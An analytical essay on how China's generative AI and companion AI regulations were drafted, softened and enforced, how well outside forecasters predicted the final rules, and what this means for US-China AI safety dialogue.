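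The final measures, issued in July, were much milder. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, quotes the old and new requirements for training data in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. The April draft required companies to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data, while the July version required them only to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" and to improve it on those same counts. The final measures also dropped the three-month deadline and no longer covered research or tools that companies use internally.

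Pi's *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) describes the data provisions as changing from obligations to guidelines. Angela Zhang's reading is closer to the wording. She sees a move from strict liability towards something like negligence, under which a company that makes no effort is still in breach.

Lobbying was only part of the reason. The economy was weak, youth unemployment passed 21 percent in June 2023, and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. Angela Zhang attributes the milder text to bargaining between the CAC and other ministries, in which the supporters of AI development prevailed. The timing also fits Singer and Sheehan's pattern, in which China loosens control when its leaders think the country is behind. These pressures explain why the government was willing to soften the draft, but lobbying by scholars and companies better explains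 which clauses it changed, since the final text adopted many of their suggestions.

The measures also build on the two older rules. Article 12 refers companies to the deep synthesis rules for how to label generated images and video, and Article 17 requires those with influence over public opinion to register their algorithms. But the measures drop a useful distinction that the deep synthesis rules made between companies that offer a service and those that supply the technology, and call them all "providers". As Pi points out, a small firm that builds an app on another company's model must therefore prevent discrimination in the selection of training data it has never seen.

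### From registration to licensing

The July text left the registration procedure unchanged, but officials changed it in practice by refusing to accept a company's filing until they were satisfied that its model was safe, including politically safe. For chatbots, registration went from a record filed after launch to something close to a licence. Pi and colleagues now distinguish two tracks, one for algorithms and one for large models. The second involves testing and repeated consultations with local CAC offices, and they find no explicit legal basis for this arrangement.

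At first, companies had to work out informally what would satisfy the officials. In October 2023 a standards committee, TC260, published a draft standard with numerical thresholds. According to Sheehan, less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and over 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer.

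The national standard that grew out of this work, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. A company must sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others, so a company can't pass the test with a chatbot that won't discuss politics at all.

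Companies helped to write the standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the drafting organisations, though Tencent is not. The named drafters also include Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who had welcomed the July 2023 measures, arguing that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. The list of drafters is much firmer evidence of outside participation than the history of the term "deep synthesis", although it does not show whose arguments prevailed. The drafts show one concession. The first required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources, and ChinAI notes that later ones dropped it.

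The number of approved services has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that run on already approved models had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The separate, wider algorithm registry had 5,822 entries in November 2025, most of them for generative AI.

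### How strict is it?

Scholars disagree about how strict the regime is, partly because they are judging different things. Angela Zhang, writing in 2024, considers it lenient. She thinks the softened measures signal to investors, regulators and courts that the government wants the industry to grow, and she warns that the leniency could lead to serious accidents. But she also calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and says China was the only country to have one for such services. Zou and Zhang emphasise the burden on companies. Article 9 treats a chatbot's provider as the producer of whatever the chatbot writes, so the provider is directly liable for the content and can also be liable for failing to stop its spread. Some Chinese critics find this too onerous, but Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that whoever trains a model helps determine what it writes.

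Both views can be right. A company must pass a demanding test, especially on political content, to launch a public chatbot, but the measures don't apply if it uses the same model only internally. On matters such as copyright, Angela Zhang finds that the measures mostly repeat existing law without settling what it requires. Later technical standards have clarified what companies must do, but Singer and Sheehan still describe them as "highly burdensome".

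It is harder to establish how strictly officials apply the standards. The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so the rising total could reflect easier approval, better-prepared companies or more applicants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the tougher provisions are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. The CAC does act against products already on the market. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the monthly digest of the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over ten times the number of services it had approved, which suggests that many developers released products without approval.

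## Can other governments use the account to predict and influence Chinese AI rules?

Sheehan hopes his history will help foreign governments anticipate new Chinese rules, and he sees a way for ideas from abroad to shape them. Since he published it, the CAC has regulated companion AI, meaning chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative. The new rules are a fair test of both prediction and influence, because several people made forecasts while the text was still changing and the Chinese debate drew on an American lawsuit.

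### Forecasting the companion AI measures

On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for any public service that simulates a human personality and offers "emotional interactions", according to the translation published with Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Nearly every chatbot could fit that description. The draft also barred companies from training models on users' conversations unless each user gave separate consent. Existing standards let companies use conversations by default, provided users can reach an opt-out within four clicks. Geopolitechs, a blog by an analyst at a large Chinese technology company, predicted that the new requirement would make this data almost impossible to obtain.

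In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the consent clause was "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely". They also doubted that the CAC would impose such strict duties on every chatbot, because doing so would hurt Chinese competitiveness. Jeffrey Ding predicted in ChinAI that companies would resist the consent clause and that the CAC would weaken a requirement for training data to reflect "core socialist values", the party's official list of virtues.

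The final measures came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises them article by article, so the forecasts can be scored.

| Provision | Draft | Final version | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any human-like "emotional interactions" | Only ongoing emotional interaction | Singer and Sheehan expected a narrower scope: correct |
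| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all user conversations | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Singer and Sheehan expected a softer clause: correct |
| Socialist values in training data | Required | Still required | ChinAI expected a weaker clause: mostly wrong |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor | Neither predicted a ban |

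Singer and Sheehan's predictions were good, though they were less sure how the CAC would narrow the scope. They suggested it might regulate a type of behaviour instead of a type of product, and the final text does some of both. Article 2 now specifies "continuous" emotional interaction, as the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) shows. The measures also explicitly exclude services such as customer service, work assistants and educational tools if they don't offer such interaction.

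It is still unclear which services the rules cover. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), which appeared on a Chinese government website, lists customer service among the uses of human-like interaction, although the rules specifically exclude it. A general chatbot that someone turns to for comfort every night is a harder case. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft technical standards, had proposed that a conversation count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system reads the user's emotions, that reading affects its answers, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". In July an official at China's electronics standards institute was still calling for supporting standards.

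Ding was right that the text would change but mostly wrong about socialist values. The reference to those values remains, although Latham & Watkins' summary omits the draft's call for data that also reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Ding had reasoned from the softening of a 2023 clause on training-data quality, whereas the values clause concerns ideology. The 2024 study gives good grounds for treating ideology differently, since content control stayed central in both of Sheehan's cases. A close reader of the study might therefore have expected the values clause to survive.

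Neither Ding nor the Carnegie researchers predicted that some provisions would become tougher. Besides banning virtual partners for minors, the final measures add fines that were not in the draft: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches, and up to 200,000 yuan if a breach harms someone's life or health. Stricter rules for children could reasonably have been expected, since China already limits how long minors can play video games. But the forecasters had watched the CAC retreat in 2023 and were mainly looking for it to do so again.

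Four other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final text: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, in that order. The NDRC, which handles economic planning, was also listed directly after the CAC in 2023. Its position is consistent with the text having become less burdensome for developers, but the order doesn't show which agency asked for which change. No health or education agency signed, although much of the text is about suicide and children.

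The forecasts provide only weak support for the policy funnel. Ding reasoned from a precedent, and Singer and Sheehan mainly from the cost to industry. Someone who knew nothing about the funnel, but had noticed that the CAC tends to relax whatever costs companies most, would have got the same two provisions right. All three forecasters were also working from a published draft. Predicting what the CAC will regulate next would be more useful to a foreign government, but it is harder.

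There were some clues before the draft regulation appeared. The 2023 generative AI measures included a vague call to prevent addiction. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which listed "addiction and dependence" on human-like AI among the technology's risks. The draft followed three months later. A careful reader who paid attention to technical committees, as Sheehan does, would have found the right documents but could not have told from them when the draft would come.

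### The national law that has not arrived

In his 2023 overview, Sheehan also forecast that, in the longer term, the separate regulations would lead to a capstone national AI law. On 4 November 2026 Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no such law. Two days later the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but the agreement does not regulate AI in China.

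The forecast may still come true. The day before Caixin's report, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, said China would speed up work on basic and comprehensive AI legislation. In March, the justice minister had promised faster research on the subject. But a government that had prepared in 2023 for a single Chinese AI law would have spent three years watching the wrong process, because China kept issuing narrow regulations instead. Sheehan now describes this as a deliberate style, which Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible".

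The delay is some evidence against the view that the world of ideas is often the most consequential layer. Chinese scholars have made plenty of proposals, including a suggested text for the law from Zhejiang University as recently as October 2026, but these haven't persuaded the government to go ahead with it. In their July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan say that China put off the law during a wider push for development after ChatGPT appeared.

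### Leaders' confidence and the economy

That paper divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the state invested heavily and regulated little. It then cracked down, at a time when Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition and the economy rebounded, growing by 8.4 percent in 2021. The CAC wrote the recommendation and deep synthesis rules in this period. In late 2022 ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth slumped, and the government loosened its controls. The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Leaders regained their confidence in Chinese technology, but the economy remained weak.

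The cycle helps explain why 2021 was a good year for regulators to restrict internet platforms, but not why the restrictions covered delivery riders. A foreign official would want to use the cycle to judge how strict the next rule is likely to be, and Sheehan's earlier method to work out what the rule might contain.

If the leadership's confidence determines whether scholars and companies are heard, then mid-level actors choose the details within limits set by top leaders. Sheehan's claim that top leaders "have not been the key players" may fairly describe how the first two rules were drafted, but it is too strong for AI policy as a whole.

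The cycle also has weaknesses. Singer and Sheehan describe official concern about algorithms before 2020 as "largely theoretical", yet by then the CAC had already punished Toutiao and written rules on personalisation. Three turning points are also little evidence for a pattern. And Singer and Sheehan offer another possible reason for the recent easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a politically unwelcome answer does less damage than a post that millions of people see. If officials concluded this, they could have relaxed their rules for chatbots even in a strong economy.

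The cycle gives no clear prediction for the current period, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, because technological confidence favours control and a weak economy favours restraint. The companion AI measures look like a compromise, since the CAC regulated a new subject but relaxed the most expensive duties. But the cycle could have explained harsher measures, or none at all, almost as easily afterwards.

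Xi has meanwhile become more directly involved in AI. In 2025 he warned a study session of the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. In Sheehan's funnel, this lets more ideas through the filter, because Chinese experts who had for some time been raising dangers such as loss of human control can now cite Xi. The warning also makes Sheehan's argument from state media's silence about Xi less useful for future rules.

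Even so, a statement from party leaders is not much help in predicting what will follow or when. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and Singer and Sheehan report that months then passed without clear signs of a government-linked safety institution. On this point, Sheehan's original advice to watch the people who turn such phrases into requirements still seems right.

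### Borrowing from abroad

The 2024 study finds American sources in early Chinese coverage of deepfakes. This is unsurprising, since deepfakes first became notorious on an American website. The sources show how Chinese writers learned about the problem, but not why the CAC chose any particular rule.

The debate over companion AI offers better evidence. After a teenager in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Google and the companion app Character.ai, alleging that he had become attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. China had no case as prominent, and Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited this one. They say this attention led the standards body to include emotional dependence in its September 2025 framework.

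Official advisers also cited foreign examples openly. Geopolitechs reports that a commentary accompanying the draft, written by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, cited the Character.ai lawsuits, Italian penalties against the companion app Replika, and new laws in California and New York. This is more evidence of foreign influence than Sheehan had for New York City's directory of algorithms. But the commentary is a public justification, and an official who had already decided to regulate would have good reason to show that other countries were doing the same.

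Some of the provisions are similar too. California's law, signed in October 2025, calls for a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and the Chinese draft called for one after two. Both require chatbots to direct users at risk of self-harm towards help. Singer and Sheehan think the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely. But Chinese regulators had years of experience with time limits for games and could have come up with a two-hour reminder on their own. The lawsuit probably influenced the Chinese draft more, by putting the problem on the agenda, than the provisions of the American laws did.

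Chinese officials borrowed from these cases because they found them useful, not because of foreign pressure. The mother in Florida was suing an American company, and California's legislators were protecting Californians. The officials left out the part of California's law that lets users sue for damages, and gave enforcement to the CAC. China can therefore adopt foreign ideas without the political arrangements that surrounded them in their country of origin.

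Organised persuasion has achieved less, judging by Singer and Sheehan's 2025 paper. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans had sent technical specialists to talk about safety while the Chinese delegation consisted mainly of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. Prominent Western scientists were also urging China to set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and in early 2025 China launched an AI Safety and Development Association that describes itself as one. Around the same time, sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. The association and the commitments are the closest that persuasion from abroad has come to success, but neither is a binding rule.

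A foreign government that wants to influence Chinese rules may do best by regulating well at home and publishing the results in a form that Chinese scholars can use. It would have little say over which parts they adopted. Campaigning openly for an idea could make China less likely to adopt it, since a Chinese scholar might find it harder to promote something that the US government had demanded.

### What should Washington do?

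In 2024, Sheehan advised that the United States needed to understand the rules of the country it was competing with. He went further in June 2026, after President Trump cancelled an order creating voluntary government tests of powerful new models and then signed a weaker version. Trump had said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) replied that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations.

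Sheehan attributes the progress mainly to researchers, engineering and capital, and does not claim that regulation caused it. He also reports that, because of the rules, some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. His example refutes the claim that heavy regulation must stop a country from catching up, but it does not show how much faster China might have moved without the rules. A country trying to keep a lead may also care more about a few months' delay than one that is behind.

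In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems out of self-interest and the two exchange information that helps both do it better. For example, they might share methods for testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He also thinks the two governments don't need to trust each other, because experts who talk to their counterparts for long enough can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

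Such exchanges could also give away useful technology, since a test for a dangerous ability can help someone develop that ability. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that add far more to safety than to capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so officials would have to judge techniques case by case.

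Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see Chinese regulation mainly as a commercial and political threat. China promotes its approach at the United Nations and in developing countries, and its cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also spread its standards. If other countries adopt those standards, Chinese companies will export more easily, and American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. Chinese rules treat the regime's security as part of a model's safety, and one benchmark from a government think tank tests models on "sensitive politics".

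Sheehan would agree with some of this. He opposes copying China's approach and says that many parts of it conflict with American values. They differ partly because he is concerned with what happens inside the two countries, while Wong and Fedasiuk are concerned with markets elsewhere. The commercial harm they describe is also largely a prediction, and they allow that Chinese engagement may have been more performance than substance. But they also warn that American praise for Chinese regulatory methods could help China sell those methods, including their political content, to other governments, a risk that Sheehan's two articles do not address. Their remedy is for Washington to take part in writing international rules.

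The American and Chinese governments have adopted part of what Sheehan proposed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides agreed during Xi's visit to the United States in September to a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

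On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is close to Sheehan's proposal. As Bessent described them, neither the exchange nor the incident channel would require China to change a regulation. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails of his own.

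The setting is further from what Sheehan wanted. He had warned against letting the dialogue become a place where China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry says the first session took place within the trade negotiations, in a round that also covered tariff reductions. This gives negotiators an easy opportunity to propose such a bargain, though it doesn't mean that anyone did. It also puts trade officials in charge of a subject on which, if the 2024 study is right, the CAC's drafters and their expert advisers have the most influence. Sheehan also recommends unofficial meetings between experts, which may matter more to a government hoping to affect the wording of a Chinese rule.
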